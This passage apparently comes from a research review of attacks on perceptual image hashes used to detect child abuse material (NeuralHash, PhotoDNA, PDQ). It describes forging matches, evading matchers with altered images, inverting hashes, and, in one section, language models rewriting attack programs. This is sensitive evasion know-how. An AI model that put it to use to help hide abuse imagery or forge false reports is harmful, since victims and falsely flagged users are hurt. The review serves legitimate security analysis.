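The threshold still makes the attack harder. The attacker must craft 30 images per victim, which takes about 30 times the effort of crafting one, but needs to extract the function only once. All 30 could share one listed hash under the protocol's counting method, as the kitten pictures of September 2021 shared the beagle's, unless Apple's unnamed mechanism for duplicates caught them. The pictures must also look harmless, because the attacker has to persuade the victim to keep them in a library that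 uploads to iCloud.

Apple reserved the right to lower the threshold after measuring real error rates, provided that the chance of a false flag stayed below one in a trillion. If Apple had replaced its assumed error rate with the measured 3 in 100 million, a threshold of nine matches would have met that limit, even for a library of 5.8 million photos. The lower threshold would have caught people with smaller collections of abuse images, but an attacker would have needed only nine crafted pictures to reach it.

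### Did the collisions matter?

Educated Guesswork argues that the collisions changed little, partly because an attacker would still face several obstacles. Forging a match requires a hash from Apple's list, which Apple kept secret, and the forged match would then have to get past the second hash and the human reviewer. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher, took a similar view in remarks quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*. He thought people could use forged matches only to annoy Apple's response team with garbage images until Apple introduced a filter.

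Attackers may still want to annoy the response team. Abelson and colleagues observe that false alarms are a standard way to disable alarm systems of all kinds. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had released a toolkit for making second preimages. Protesters, or people who distribute abuse images, could have used it to overwhelm Apple with false matches. Educated Guesswork also concedes that human review is probably good at preventing false reports to the police but would cope badly with a huge number of cases.

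But the reviewers see only images that also match under the second hash, so an attacker who wants to flood them needs images that match under both. An image made to match only under NeuralHash would probably use no more than a little of Apple's computing time. The dispute therefore depends largely on the second hash, about which Apple published almost nothing.

According to Educated Guesswork, the second hash has to be both secret and independent of NeuralHash, since otherwise an attacker could craft one image to match under both. The hashes are independent if two images with the same NeuralHash are unlikely to share a value under the second function. The blog's author guessed that Apple had used a design similar to NeuralHash with different features, and asked Apple to publish figures on the overlap. Secrecy was easier to achieve because the second hash ran only on servers, so nobody could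 extract it from a phone. If it leaked, Apple could have replaced it without changing any phone's software, although the child safety organisations would have had to recompute their hashes.

Abelson and colleagues are more pessimistic, because an alteration that confuses one perceptual hash often confuses others, but their evidence on this point concerns evasion. A forged match must produce a hash at or near a listed value under both functions, which is much less likely by chance. The 2020 experiments also found that collisions very rarely carried over between hand-designed and learned hashes. A hand-designed second hash would therefore probably have stopped most images crafted against NeuralHash, while a hash similar to NeuralHash might have let more of them through.

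If the second hash failed completely and 10,000 protesters each put 30 crafted pictures in their own accounts, reviewers would have 300,000 pictures to look at. At five seconds each, that is about 420 hours of work, or a week for ten people. Facebook employed 15,000 moderators at the time, so a company of Apple's size could have handled a single protest. An automated campaign lasting months would be more harmful, because genuine cases would be waiting in the same queue.

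The layers seem to protect an individual victim fairly well. Someone who received 30 kitten pictures crafted to match would probably have kept their account and never heard from the police. Apple's servers would have decrypted low-resolution copies of those pictures but not of the victim's other photos, unless some of those matched too.

### Images that never match

The match threshold, the second hash and human review do not help against evasion. If someone alters a listed image until its NeuralHash no longer matches, the server cannot open the voucher, so the second hash never runs on the image and no reviewer sees it.

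Let $m$ be the share of uploaded copies of listed images that match, $s$ the share of those matches that the second hash confirms, and $r$ the share of the remainder that reviewers confirm. Leaving the account threshold aside, the system detects a share

$$m\,s\,r\le m.$$

Adding another check after the match multiplies the left-hand side by one more number that is at most 1. The same multiplication can make false alarms rarer, but checks after a match cannot recover misses and may add more.

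The account threshold certainly adds some missed detections, because Apple would never have flagged a person with 29 listed images. Forsyth (2021), a computer vision researcher to whom Apple had shown its test results, describes the rate of missed matches as "moderate" in *Apple's CSAM detection technology*. He still thought the system was nearly certain to identify anyone who tried to store many known images. Both can be true if the misses are independent. Suppose the matcher misses a quarter of listed images. Someone with 40 of them would have 30 matches on average, and Apple would flag a little over half of such accounts. With 60 images, it would flag almost all of them.

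If an offender alters every image before uploading it, the system can miss them all together, and having a large collection no longer makes the offender easier to detect. In July 2021, Forsyth expected the lack of feedback to prevent this, since users would never learn which images had matched. A month later, anyone with a listed image could get that feedback by running the extracted function. Bhowmick and colleagues had accepted that a dishonest user could cause an undercount by hiding photos from the system, and they did not require the protocol to prevent it.

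A second hash can catch images that the first one misses if it runs on every upload and either hash can flag an image. Abelson and colleagues describe adding more hashes on the server as a proposed defence against evasion, and say Apple claimed it would do this. But Apple's second hash ran only on images that NeuralHash had already matched, so it could not have caught the ones NeuralHash missed. Apple would have needed to read a derivative of every photo to run the second hash on all of them, and it had designed the encryption to prevent that. False matches from either hash would then also have counted.

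The blog Educated Guesswork raised the opposite possibility of returning to cryptographic hashes. Forgery would then be practically impossible, so Apple could drop both the second hash and the visual inspection. Evasion would become trivial, but the post notes that it was already fairly easy for anyone who had NeuralHash. The loss in detection would depend on how many of the images flagged by existing matchers are bit-for-bit copies of listed files, and the blog's author knew of no public data on that.

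## How attacks on PhotoDNA became cheap

Microsoft kept PhotoDNA secret, and the first published attacks came only in 2021, twelve years after its launch. NeuralHash, which Apple put on every iPhone, had its first collision within hours once a working copy existed. The 2021 attacks on PhotoDNA took hours of computing per image, but by March 2026 a laptop could do the same work in seconds or minutes. The function seems to have stayed the same over those five years, while outsiders learned much more about it.

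### A secret with many copies

Organisations that want PhotoDNA must sign a confidentiality agreement, and users of Microsoft's cloud version accept terms that restrict access even to scan results. Neither Microsoft nor NCMEC has explained the secrecy. Prokos and colleagues assume that both fear public analysis would make detection less effective.

But Microsoft could not keep the function on its own machines. According to Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ*, companies originally had to build the technology into their own systems, and the cloud service came later. Microsoft also offers it free to police forces and to the makers of their tools, according to its *PhotoDNA* page. The code could leak from any of these installations.

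In 2020 someone extracted a compiled PhotoDNA library from forensic software, and in 2021 it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA* places the leak at around the time of the NeuralHash collisions. Anyone with the library could compute the PhotoDNA hash of any picture, but it consisted of machine instructions, which are hard to read, so researchers at first used it without knowing how it worked.

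Microsoft offered no official version to compare the leaked library with. Prokos and colleagues judged it genuine because it behaved as a perceptual hash should and because others had found that it fitted Farid's published outline of PhotoDNA. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later also used leaked code, and found that some unaltered photographs of different faces had very similar hashes.

### Forging matches without the formula

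Prokos and colleagues released their attacks in November 2021 and published them at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. They were mainly worried about proposals to scan encrypted messages. Such a system might send matching messages to the provider, so a forged match could expose an innocent user's encrypted message.

One scenario Prokos and colleagues describe is surveillance. An attacker crafts a harmless-looking picture to match a listed hash and posts it in an anonymous channel. Anyone who forwards the picture triggers a match, and an attacker who can see the match notifications learns who forwarded it. The attacker could be a dishonest provider, an employee or someone who has broken into the provider's systems. Human review doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the notification. Prokos and colleagues point out that American prosecutors charged Twitter employees in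 2019 with spying on critics of Saudi Arabia.

Before attacking PhotoDNA, they had to guess its matching threshold, which Microsoft has not disclosed. They hashed 157 clearly different photographs and measured the distance between each pair of hashes by adding up the differences between their 144 numbers. The closest pair was 1,809 apart, so they set the threshold at 1,800.

The thresholds that operators use could be higher or lower. At 1,800, the library made no false matches in the tests, but it found only 34 to 71 per cent of the matches it should have found among compressed, cropped and otherwise altered copies. An operator who wanted to catch more of those copies would need a higher threshold, which would make forgery easier. But 157 photographs are far too few to show how often a threshold would produce false matches among billions of uploads, and an operator worried about them might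 choose a lower one.

For the main experiment, Prokos and colleagues took 30 random pairs of ImageNet pictures and tried to alter one picture in each pair until its hash matched the other's. Each attempt ran for 20,000 rounds of estimating a useful change and applying it, which took about four hours on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card. In 17 of the 30 attempts, the distance between the two hashes fell below 1,800, and the best forgery came within 342 of its target.

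The success rate is uncertain. The paper reports 17 out of 30, but its comparison of several versions of the attack gives rates of 83 to 90 per cent, and it does not explain the difference. Prokos and colleagues repeated the figure of 17 out of 30 in their conference slides.

Each run takes four hours, whether or not it succeeds. Thirty runs take 120 hours, which is about 7 hours per success if 17 succeed and 4.4 hours if 27 do. An attacker who stopped as soon as the picture matched would need less time. In one example, the distance fell below 1,800 after 8,200 rounds, or roughly an hour and forty minutes. Prokos and colleagues say that better programming would probably shorten the runs.

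Evasion took less than an hour, and the method needed only a yes or no answer on whether two images matched. (Madden and colleagues later designed a query-efficient attack for a similar setting.) In the published example, a photograph of a boat stayed relatively clear even when its hash was at a distance of 4,000 from the original, more than twice the assumed threshold. Keeping the real threshold secret is therefore only a modest obstacle to evasion, since an attacker can change the hash by more than is probably necessary.

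Prokos and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate PhotoDNA. They hoped to use the imitation's gradients, which they could calculate exactly, to make pictures that would fool the original. None did, because the imitation was too inaccurate. They could test any picture with the library, but they still lacked a usable model of the function.

### Recovering pictures from their hashes

Microsoft had long said that a PhotoDNA hash is "not reversible" and that nobody could use one to recreate an image. The case that PhotoDNA protects privacy depends largely on this. Platforms and child protection organisations exchange hashes of abuse images, and a hash that revealed the picture would expose the victim again.

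The main public evidence that PhotoDNA hashes can't be reversed came from Nadeem, Franqueira and Zhai, who worked with Microsoft in 2019. They trained a small neural network to classify pictures from their hashes, and when it failed, they concluded that PhotoDNA resisted such attacks. This evidence is weak because a different network, or one trained on more data, might succeed.

Athalye tested the claim directly once the library was available. He hashed large collections of pictures and trained a network, which he called Ribosome, to produce a 100 by 100 pixel image from the 144 numbers of a hash. The results were about as detailed as a thumbnail and often showed the rough shape of a body or face. He selected most of the published examples for quality, but he also shows five chosen at random.

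A hash of 144 numbers cannot determine the 10,000 pixels of such an image. It records how strong the edges are in each part of the picture, and the network fills in the rest with whatever was common in its training data. Athalye's network added colour, which PhotoDNA discards at the start. When he trained it only on photographs of celebrities, it tended to produce faces regardless of what the original showed, so a convincing face in a reconstruction may come more from the training pictures than from the person in the original. The pose and outline are better evidence of what the hash reveals.

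The attack needs little equipment. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* describes a similar network that was trained on 1,000 celebrity photographs in about 86 hours, using a graphics processor from 2015. Its reconstructions showed features such as hair length and face shape. Of the four hash functions in the study, PhotoDNA arguably gave the best reconstructions, perhaps because its hashes are the longest. The network needs to be trained only once and can then process any number of hashes.

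### From a leaked library to a formula

In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel gave the first mathematical description of PhotoDNA in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. They call their version "Alleged PhotoDNA" because Microsoft has not published the original, but the two produced identical hashes on a large collection of test images.

The description showed that the function is piecewise linear, which makes it much easier to attack. Deryck and colleagues used this property to make exact collisions and second preimages that still looked good, and images that looked the same as the originals but had very different hashes. They report that the attacks had success rates at or near 100 per cent and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop.

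A one-minute forgery is 240 times faster than a four-hour run, and a ten-second forgery is 1,440 times faster. These ratios are rough, since the computers differed and Prokos and colleagues had not tried to make their code fast. The forgeries are also better, because an exact match works at any threshold, whereas a forgery that comes within 1,788 of its target works only if the operator's threshold is at least that high.

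The paper is a preprint, and whether an attack counts as successful depends partly on how much visible damage to the image one accepts. But Deryck and colleagues tested their images on PhotoDNA itself as well as on their own version, so the results do not depend only on the description of PhotoDNA.

They also used the same mathematical techniques to recover the rough shapes of pictures from their hashes. The method appears not to have relied on a network trained on similar pictures. If so, the shapes came from the hashes rather than from other photographs, which makes this stronger evidence against irreversibility than Athalye's reconstructions.

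### Why piecewise linearity makes the search easy

A function is piecewise linear if its inputs divide into regions and, within each region, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Take a toy function of two pixel values, which is not part of PhotoDNA:

$$f(x,y)=|x-2y|.$$

Where $x$ is at least $2y$, the function is $x-2y$, so raising $x$ by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising $y$ by 1 lowers it by 2. Where $x$ is less than $2y$, the function is $2y-x$, so both effects reverse.

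Suppose a picture has $x=10$ and $y=4$, which gives an output of 2, and an attacker wants an output of 12. One solution is to raise $x$ to 20 and leave $y$ alone. A less visible one changes both pixels in proportion to their effect on the output, adding $t$ to $x$ and subtracting $2t$ from $y$. The output becomes

$$(10+t)-2(4-2t)=2+5t,$$

which equals 12 when $t=2$. The new pixel values are 12 and 0. The total change, measured as a straight-line distance, is $\sqrt{2^2+4^2}\approx4.5$, compared with 10 for the first solution.

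The attacker needed only one calculation because the weights stayed the same between the old values and the new ones. If the function were curved, the weights would change along the way, and the attacker would have to take small steps and recalculate after each one. In a piecewise linear function, the weights change only at a boundary such as $x=2y$. An attacker who reaches a boundary can switch to the next region's weights and continue.

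PhotoDNA has 144 outputs, so within a region a forger must satisfy up to 144 linear equations. The function shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 pixels and removes the colour, leaving 676 values, according to a 2021 blog post by Neal Krawetz that Prokos and colleagues summarise. These values are the unknowns, and because they far outnumber the equations, there are usually many solutions. The forger can look for the one that changes the picture least, which is a standard problem called quadratic programming that ordinary software solves quickly. Deryck and colleagues used quadratic programming along with gradient-based methods.

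Someone who has only the library has to find the weights by experiment. The toy function needs two trials, one that changes $x$ slightly and one that changes $y$ slightly. The pictures in the 2021 attack had 400 by 400 pixels in three colours, or 480,000 values, so measuring each weight separately would have taken 480,000 trials for a single step. Prokos and colleagues instead changed all the pixels at random and averaged the effects, which takes far fewer trials but gives only an approximate direction.

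Rounding also makes the attack harder. PhotoDNA outputs whole numbers, and if the toy function did too, raising $x$ from 10 to 10.1 would leave the output at 2, so the attacker would learn nothing. An attacker who knows the formula can leave out the rounding during the search and then check the finished picture with the real function.

This probably explains why Prokos and colleagues called PhotoDNA non-differentiable, meaning that nobody could calculate gradients through it, while Deryck and colleagues call it differentiable. A piecewise linear function has no single slope exactly on a boundary between pieces, but it has one everywhere else, which is enough for a search. The main obstacle to calculating gradients in 2021 was the lack of a description of PhotoDNA, since Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had already calculated them for simpler hashes whose operations they knew.

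### What Microsoft has said

Prokos and colleagues told Microsoft about their results before publication, kept their attack code private, and left out most confidential details of the algorithm. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say their own discussions with Microsoft have been constructive and have focused on fixing the shortcomings they found.

The security news site CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the 2026 attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use. It adds that details were withheld for safety reasons, so it is unclear which attacks Microsoft meant. The confirmation still matters because researchers working with leaked code cannot establish on their own that the code matches what platforms run today.

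Neither CyberInsider nor the researchers mention a repaired version. A small repair might not help much, since attackers could extract and analyse the new function as they did the old one. If it were still piecewise linear, it would also still be easy to attack. Replacing the function altogether would make the existing hash lists useless.

### What secrecy bought

Secrecy appears to have delayed the attacks by about a decade. Anyone who wanted to craft an image to fool PhotoDNA needed access to a copy or had to work from guesses and partial descriptions. During that time, according to Microsoft, PhotoDNA helped platforms and investigators find millions of abuse images. Because the system finds abuse material every day, a ten-year delay is a considerable benefit, even if the secret eventually gets out.

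But the delay may have been shorter than the published record suggests. The person who extracted the function in 2020 may not have been the first, since an offender who did so earlier would have had no reason to announce it. None of these studies, however, reports an offender using such an attack, so nobody outside the platforms can say how much detection has worsened since the leak.

Secrecy also kept away the people most likely to report a weakness. Athalye thinks the closed design is probably why so few researchers had studied PhotoDNA. Piecewise linearity is a fairly obvious flaw, and a cryptographer with the formula could probably have spotted it in 2009. Microsoft could then have changed the function while the hash lists were still short.

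The results for PDQ, whose design is public, suggest that publishing a design need not make it easier to attack. Prokos and colleagues forged matches for all 30 of their pairs within about three hours, on a 72-core processor without a graphics card, but the forgeries were noisier than those for PhotoDNA. In the best version of each attack, the average change to the picture was about 78 for PDQ and 43 for PhotoDNA on the same scale. They consider PDQ somewhat more robust against forgery, presumably because of this added noise, since their attack succeeded more often on PDQ than on PhotoDNA. The comparison is loose because the two thresholds are not equivalent, but it gives no sign that PhotoDNA's secret design is better than PDQ's public one.

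In the notation used for NeuralHash, secrecy raised $E$, the one-time effort of obtaining and understanding the function, but had no lasting effect on $c$, the effort per image. The leak supplied a working copy in 2021, but the formula was not published until 2026, when $c$ fell from hours to minutes or less. The library had contained everything needed to derive the formula all along, so the five-year gap reflects how long it took for someone to do the work and publish it, and is a poor guide to how difficult the work was.

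PhotoDNA twice became easier to attack without any action by Microsoft or the platforms. Their own measurements would not have shown either change, because PhotoDNA returns no match for an image altered to evade it, just as it does for any other picture that isn't on the list. The platforms learned from researchers how difficult the attacks were.

A forger needs target hashes, and the hash lists are still secret. Client-side scanning could weaken that protection. Deryck and colleagues warn about plans to store large hash databases on every user's device. Anyone who extracted such a database could forge matches to its hashes and try to recover the outlines of the abuse images from them.

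## Evasion by an attacker who can only query the matcher

The formula that Deryck and colleagues published makes PhotoDNA easy to attack, but an attacker without it can still submit altered images and observe the matcher's responses. Success rates in experiments have varied widely. Against PDQ, one group succeeded with nearly every image and another with 1 per cent of them. The results depend on what each query returned, how many queries the attacker could make and how much the hash had to change.

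### What a query returns

A query is most useful to an attacker when it returns the hash itself. An attacker can get the hash by running the function on their own machine, as Prokos and colleagues did with PhotoDNA, and compare it with any other hash they hold. This test doesn't use the platform's list, so nobody at the platform learns of it.

A matcher that returns only a distance gives the attacker less information than one that returns the hash. A PDQ hash has 256 bits, while its distance from another hash is a whole number from 0 to 256, which carries at most about 8 bits of information. The attacker can see whether a change to the picture helped, but not which bits it flipped, and needs new queries for each new target. The black-box attacker in *Double Down on Defense* receives this kind of score. Seeing only the distance does little to hinder an evader, because evasion methods mostly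 use the hash just to compute a distance.

A matcher that answers only yes or no gives the attacker at most one bit of information per query. Suppose the matching threshold is 30 and a small change moves an image from distance 5 to distance 8. The matcher reports a match both times, so the attacker doesn't learn that the change helped. Small changes affect the answer only near the threshold. The attacker therefore starts from a version so damaged that it no longer matches, and works back towards the original while checking that each new version still doesn't match. Prokos and colleagues evaded PhotoDNA using yes or no answers, and Madden and colleagues put the number of queries at about 30,000 per image.

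Some platforms accept an upload whether or not it matches, and don't show the user the result. The attacker then has to alter the image to evade a substitute hash function and hope that it also evades the real one.

With a matcher for child abuse images, a failed test also carries a legal risk. To learn anything about evasion, the attacker has to submit a version of a listed image, which is normally a crime in itself, and a match ties that crime to an account. Madden and colleagues note that American providers must by law report suspected abuse material to NCMEC. Suppose that only 1 per cent of 30,000 queries matched, and that each match had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a report. The attacker would fail 300 times, and the chance of finishing unreported would be

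$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05.$$

On a live service, the risk of arrest limits the number of queries long before computing time does. None of the experiments below ran against a live matcher for illegal images, so their query counts apply to an attacker who has a copy of the function or is attacking a harmless service.

### When queries are free

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) assumed that the attacker could obtain as many hashes as needed without sending any to the server. This is reasonable for client-side scanning, where the hash function runs on the attacker's own phone. They tested PDQ and four simpler hand-designed hashes: aHash, dHash, pHash and a version of pHash that skips the final reduction to bits.

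For each hash function, they drew ten lists of 100,000 ImageNet images and tried to alter 1,000 images from each list. An attempt succeeded if the altered image's hash was further from the original's than the matching threshold. They tried three thresholds per function, and the attack failed on only one image, under aHash. The attack was limited to about 8 million queries per image, but most images needed only a few per cent of that.

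Jain and colleagues measured how much the attack changed each image as the root-mean-square change in pixel values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Even at the widest PDQ threshold, a change of 0.10 or less was enough to evade the matcher for 73.4 per cent of images. They call changes of this size imperceptible. That seems generous, since 0.10 is about 25 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and they also say that PDQ seemed to need the most visible changes.

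Not knowing how the function worked cost the attacker surprisingly little. The wave-pattern transform in pHash and PDQ never lengthens a change, so if $\delta$ is the change to the shrunken picture and $A$ is the part of the transform that the function keeps,

$$\|A\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2.$$

Before the reduction to bits, moving the hash by a distance $T$ therefore requires changing the picture by at least $T$. In a test of this step alone, the query attack succeeded on every image and stayed within twice that minimum for 96 per cent of them. Two white-box attacks restricted to the minimum change succeeded on 98.4 and 62.2 per cent of images.

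An operator who discovers an altered copy could add its hash to the list. To see whether this would help, Jain and colleagues attacked each of 100 images 50 times from different random starting points. The hashes of two altered copies of the same image typically differed by about the matching threshold, so listing one copy would catch few of the others. A follow-up paper, *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust*, describes similarly successful attacks on a learned hash that change the image very little.

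### The cost of a wider threshold

Jain and colleagues estimated how many false alarms a wider matching threshold would cause on WhatsApp, assuming 4.5 billion images a day and a list of 100,000 entries. At the narrowest threshold they tried, PDQ would wrongly flag about 1 million images a day. At the widest, PDQ would wrongly flag about 1.6 billion, and pHash about 3.3 billion, which is 73 per cent of all images sent. The other three functions would wrongly flag between 660 million and 1.1 billion images a day at their widest thresholds.

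Even at these thresholds, the attack could move images far enough from their originals to avoid matching them. Many altered images would still have matched something else on the list, but more or less by accident, because most pictures did, including those of innocent users. With a list of 500,000 entries and the widest threshold, only 3.4 per cent of altered images escaped pHash altogether, and 23.4 per cent escaped PDQ.

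The figure of more than a billion false flags depends on thresholds that no operator is likely to choose. The PDQ thresholds in the experiment ran from 70 to 90 bits, far above the 30 that its designers suggest. A 30-bit threshold would produce far fewer false flags but make evasion easier. The estimates are good evidence that widening the threshold can't stop this attack, but a poor guide to how many false alarms existing matchers produce.

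Jain and colleagues also modelled an account threshold like Apple's. They assumed that every user sends 1,000 images and that 100 of each offender's images are altered copies of listed ones. The altered copies matched about as rarely as ordinary photographs, so offenders and innocent users were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches.

### Transfer to other hashes and live search services

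An attacker who gets no answer from the real matcher depends on transfer, where an image altered to escape one hash function also escapes another. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, measured transfer in their own tests and then on four public image search services. Their attacker wants to stop a search from finding the original picture, as someone spreading a doctored photograph might.

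Hao and colleagues began with an attack on pHash in which each query returned the hash. In a database of about 1.28 million pictures, the attack kept the matcher from finding the originals of all 50 ImageNet photographs they tried and of 47 of 50 photographs of faces. The ImageNet pictures took about 89 rounds of adjustment on average. The visible change was small, at 0.034 on LPIPS, a measure that uses a trained neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people. Hao and colleagues consider two pictures still visually similar at about 0.1.

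The pictures altered to escape pHash also escaped four other hand-designed functions between 32 and 66 per cent of the time, depending on the function. A second version of the attack, which relied less on the exact behaviour of pHash, raised this to between 64 and 90 per cent. It also damaged the pictures more, raising the LPIPS difference on the face photographs under pHash from 0.050 to 0.082.

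Evasion seems to transfer between hash functions much better than forged matches do. A forged match has to produce a hash close to a specific one, which leaves far fewer acceptable hashes than evasion does, and in the 2020 experiments forged matches very rarely carried over between hand-designed and learned hashes. However, Hao and colleagues tested no learned functions, so their results don't show whether images altered to evade pHash would also evade NeuralHash.

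Using several hash functions at once did not stop an attacker who could query all of them. Hao and colleagues built a search that merged the results of five hashes, then altered pictures to evade all five. When given the altered pictures, the search found none of the originals. The altered ImageNet pictures differed from the originals by 0.109 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, which was about three times the difference in the attack on pHash alone.

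The live tests used photographs of models' faces that already appeared on many websites. The researchers altered these photographs against a copy of pHash on their own computer. A pilot with five photographs gave mixed results, so they strengthened the alterations before the main test with 50. They checked the results by hand and recorded how often a true match appeared among the first ten.

| Search service | True match in first ten, original photographs | True match in first ten, altered photographs |
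|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% |
| Google | 96% | 36% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% |

Hao and colleagues describe the attack as 100 per cent successful on both TinEye and Bing. The TinEye result is impressive, but Bing had found only about a third of the unaltered photographs, so there were far fewer matches for the attack to prevent. Yandex still found more than half of the originals, but the share of irrelevant pictures in its results rose from 21 to 90 per cent.

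A failed attempt to evade these services has no consequences, unlike a failed attempt against an abuse matcher. Hao and colleagues, for example, altered a misleadingly cropped photograph of an election worker. Their first version cut Google's results from 160 to 11, so they altered the photograph more heavily and got none. Someone uploading abuse images who needed a second attempt might already have been reported for the first.

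### Fewer rounds per image

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, tried to make these attacks more efficient. They argue that earlier methods wasted effort by changing individual pixels, when most hash functions respond to larger areas. PhotoDNA, for example, adds up the edges within each block, so scattered changes to single pixels partly cancel out. The new attack instead uses patterns about as large as the areas the hash function summarises.

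In tests on 50 images, the attack evaded pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA every time, after averages of 70 to 138 rounds. It also evaded NeuralHash every time, but in that case it used gradients from the extracted network. The same approach forged matches for all 50 pairs of pictures on each of the hand-designed functions. Forging a PhotoDNA match took about 500 to 550 rounds on an ordinary six-core processor. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the 20,000 rounds and four hours that Prokos and colleagues needed.

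That comparison exaggerates the improvement. Zhang and colleagues accepted any PhotoDNA forgery within 3,855 of the target hash, instead of 1,800, and their forgeries ended on average only just inside that limit. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the looser limit. Both groups based their thresholds on the closest pair among 157 different photographs, so the large gap between the two thresholds is odd.

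The attack also degraded the images, with an LPIPS difference of 0.21 to 0.24 for evading pHash and PhotoDNA and nearly 0.5 for some of the PDQ results. For pHash, these figures do not appear to show any advance over the attack by Hao and colleagues, which moved the hash further, in fewer rounds and with a much smaller visible change, although a round may not involve the same amount of work in both attacks.

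### Why one group found the hashes robust

Madden and colleagues think that earlier studies criticised these functions unfairly, because an attacker with no limits will always succeed eventually. They attacked 100 ImageNet pictures with up to 5,000 queries per image, each of which returned the hash. An evasion counted only if it changed at least 30 per cent of the hash's bits while keeping the root-mean-square pixel change below 0.10. The best of their attacks succeeded on 92 per cent of images for PhotoDNA, 28 per cent for NeuralHash and 1 per cent for PDQ.

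The PhotoDNA result fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which describes all three functions as significantly robust. The appendix's claim about evasion covers only PDQ and NeuralHash.

For PDQ, the number of queries explains most of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues reached 73.4 per cent with the same limit on pixel change and a slightly harder goal (their widest threshold was 90 of 256 bits, or 35 per cent), but they allowed up to 1,600 times as many queries.

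Madden and colleagues offer an explanation for why queries matter so much. The attacker changes the picture slightly and watches how the hash responds, but the bits flip erratically, and an estimate based on a tiny change magnifies this noise. They roughly estimate that the noise can be more than 10,000 times as strong as the signal, and they take this as a reason for confidence in the hashes. However, averaging over $K$ independent trials divides the strength of the noise by about $K$, so the erratic bits slow the attack, but an attacker with enough queries can still recover the signal.

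Madden and colleagues say that slow software restricted how many queries they could run, and their limit of 5,000 doesn't really describe either an attacker with a copy of the function or one querying a live matcher. An attacker with a copy can make millions of queries at no risk, while 5,000 would be far too many on a live matcher for abuse images.

The requirement to change 30 per cent of the bits is harder to defend. Madden and colleagues chose it because the hashes of most pairs of different pictures differ by more than that. But an evader only needs a hash that falls outside the matching threshold, not one that looks like an unrelated picture's. Their appendix gives results for easier requirements. The table shows the share of images on which their best attack succeeded, under the same limits on queries and pixel change.

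| Function | At least 10% of bits changed | At least 20% | At least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| NeuralHash | 99% | 77% | 28% |
| PDQ | 64% | 10% | 1% |

A PDQ threshold of 30 bits is about 12 per cent of the hash, so the success rate at that threshold would be between 10 and 64 per cent, probably closer to 64. If a NeuralHash match requires identical hashes, changing a single bit is enough to evade it, and the 99 per cent figure is an underestimate. PDQ is still the hardest of the three to evade, but none of them looks robust at a threshold an operator might use.

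The PhotoDNA figures are also difficult to interpret because Madden and colleagues compared the hashes bit by bit, although a PhotoDNA hash is a list of 144 numbers. In ordinary binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so a change of 1 can flip all eight bits. Counting bits may therefore make a small change in the hash look large, and the 92 per cent figure may overstate how often the attack would succeed against the distance measure that operators use.

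Limiting the pixel change also excludes attacks that need no queries. In a separate test on 1,000 pictures without that limit, Madden and colleagues found that one common photo edit changed at least 30 per cent of the hash bits for 96 to 100 per cent of images, depending on the hash function. Some offenders would care only that the subject is easy to recognise, which it can be even after an edit alters nearly every pixel.

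Their results on forged matches are more convincing. Every attempt on all three functions failed when the forged hash had to differ from the target in fewer than 10 per cent of bits, which is close to the recommended threshold for PDQ. They report that the forgeries by Prokos and colleagues met only a looser limit of 30 per cent, took between 600,000 and 2 million queries, and changed the pixels by 0.19 for PhotoDNA and 0.42 for PDQ.

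Madden and colleagues argue that the difficulty of forging matches also protects against evasion, because an evader who can't aim for a particular hash might accidentally produce another listed one. Jain and colleagues tested for such accidents and found very few at reasonable thresholds, so the difficulty mainly protects innocent people from false reports.

### Attack programs rewritten by language models

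Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, used language models to improve programs that forge matches, and did not study evasion. Their system has a model rewrite an attack program, runs and scores the new version, and repeats the process from the best versions. Each query returned the distance to the target hash. The score combined the success rate, the number of queries and the change to the pixels, and lower scores were better.

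On 30 pairs of ImageNet pictures, the best programs scored 41.2 per cent lower than the best tuned starting program for NeuralHash, 38.3 per cent lower for PDQ and 34.0 per cent lower for pHash, but only 8.1 per cent lower for PhotoDNA. The highest success rate was 0.83, or about 25 of the 30 pairs, on NeuralHash. Bhatia and Meng, also working without gradients, had matched none of their 150 NeuralHash targets exactly, although Krylov and colleagues also counted near matches.

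The success rate on NeuralHash came with heavy visible distortion, and the PhotoDNA forgeries were also badly distorted. Krylov and colleagues also used the same 30 pairs to develop and evaluate the programs, so the programs may have adapted to those pictures. Even without that problem, 25 successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 66 to 93 per cent. If the results hold on new pictures, the main benefit to an attacker will be needing less expertise, since a model could do much of the design work. The attacker would still need a copy of the function, or some other source of distances, to test each version.

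The table below compares the experiments. Pixel change is the root-mean-square measure, LPIPS is the learned measure of visual difference, and rounds are not the same as queries.

| Experiment | Goal | Answer to each query | Queries or rounds per image | Image damage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Evade PDQ and four simpler hashes | Hash | Up to about 8 million queries | Pixel change of 0.10 or less for 73.4% of images at the widest PDQ threshold | Over 99.9% |
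| Prokos and colleagues, as reported by Madden and colleagues | Evade PhotoDNA | Yes or no | About 30,000 queries | Pixel change 0.2 | 90% |
| Madden and colleagues | Evade three deployed hashes | Hash | Up to 5,000 queries | Pixel change below 0.10 | PhotoDNA 92%, NeuralHash 28%, PDQ 1% |
| Madden and colleagues | Forge matches on the same hashes | Hash | Up to 5,000 queries | Pixel change below 0.10 | 0% |
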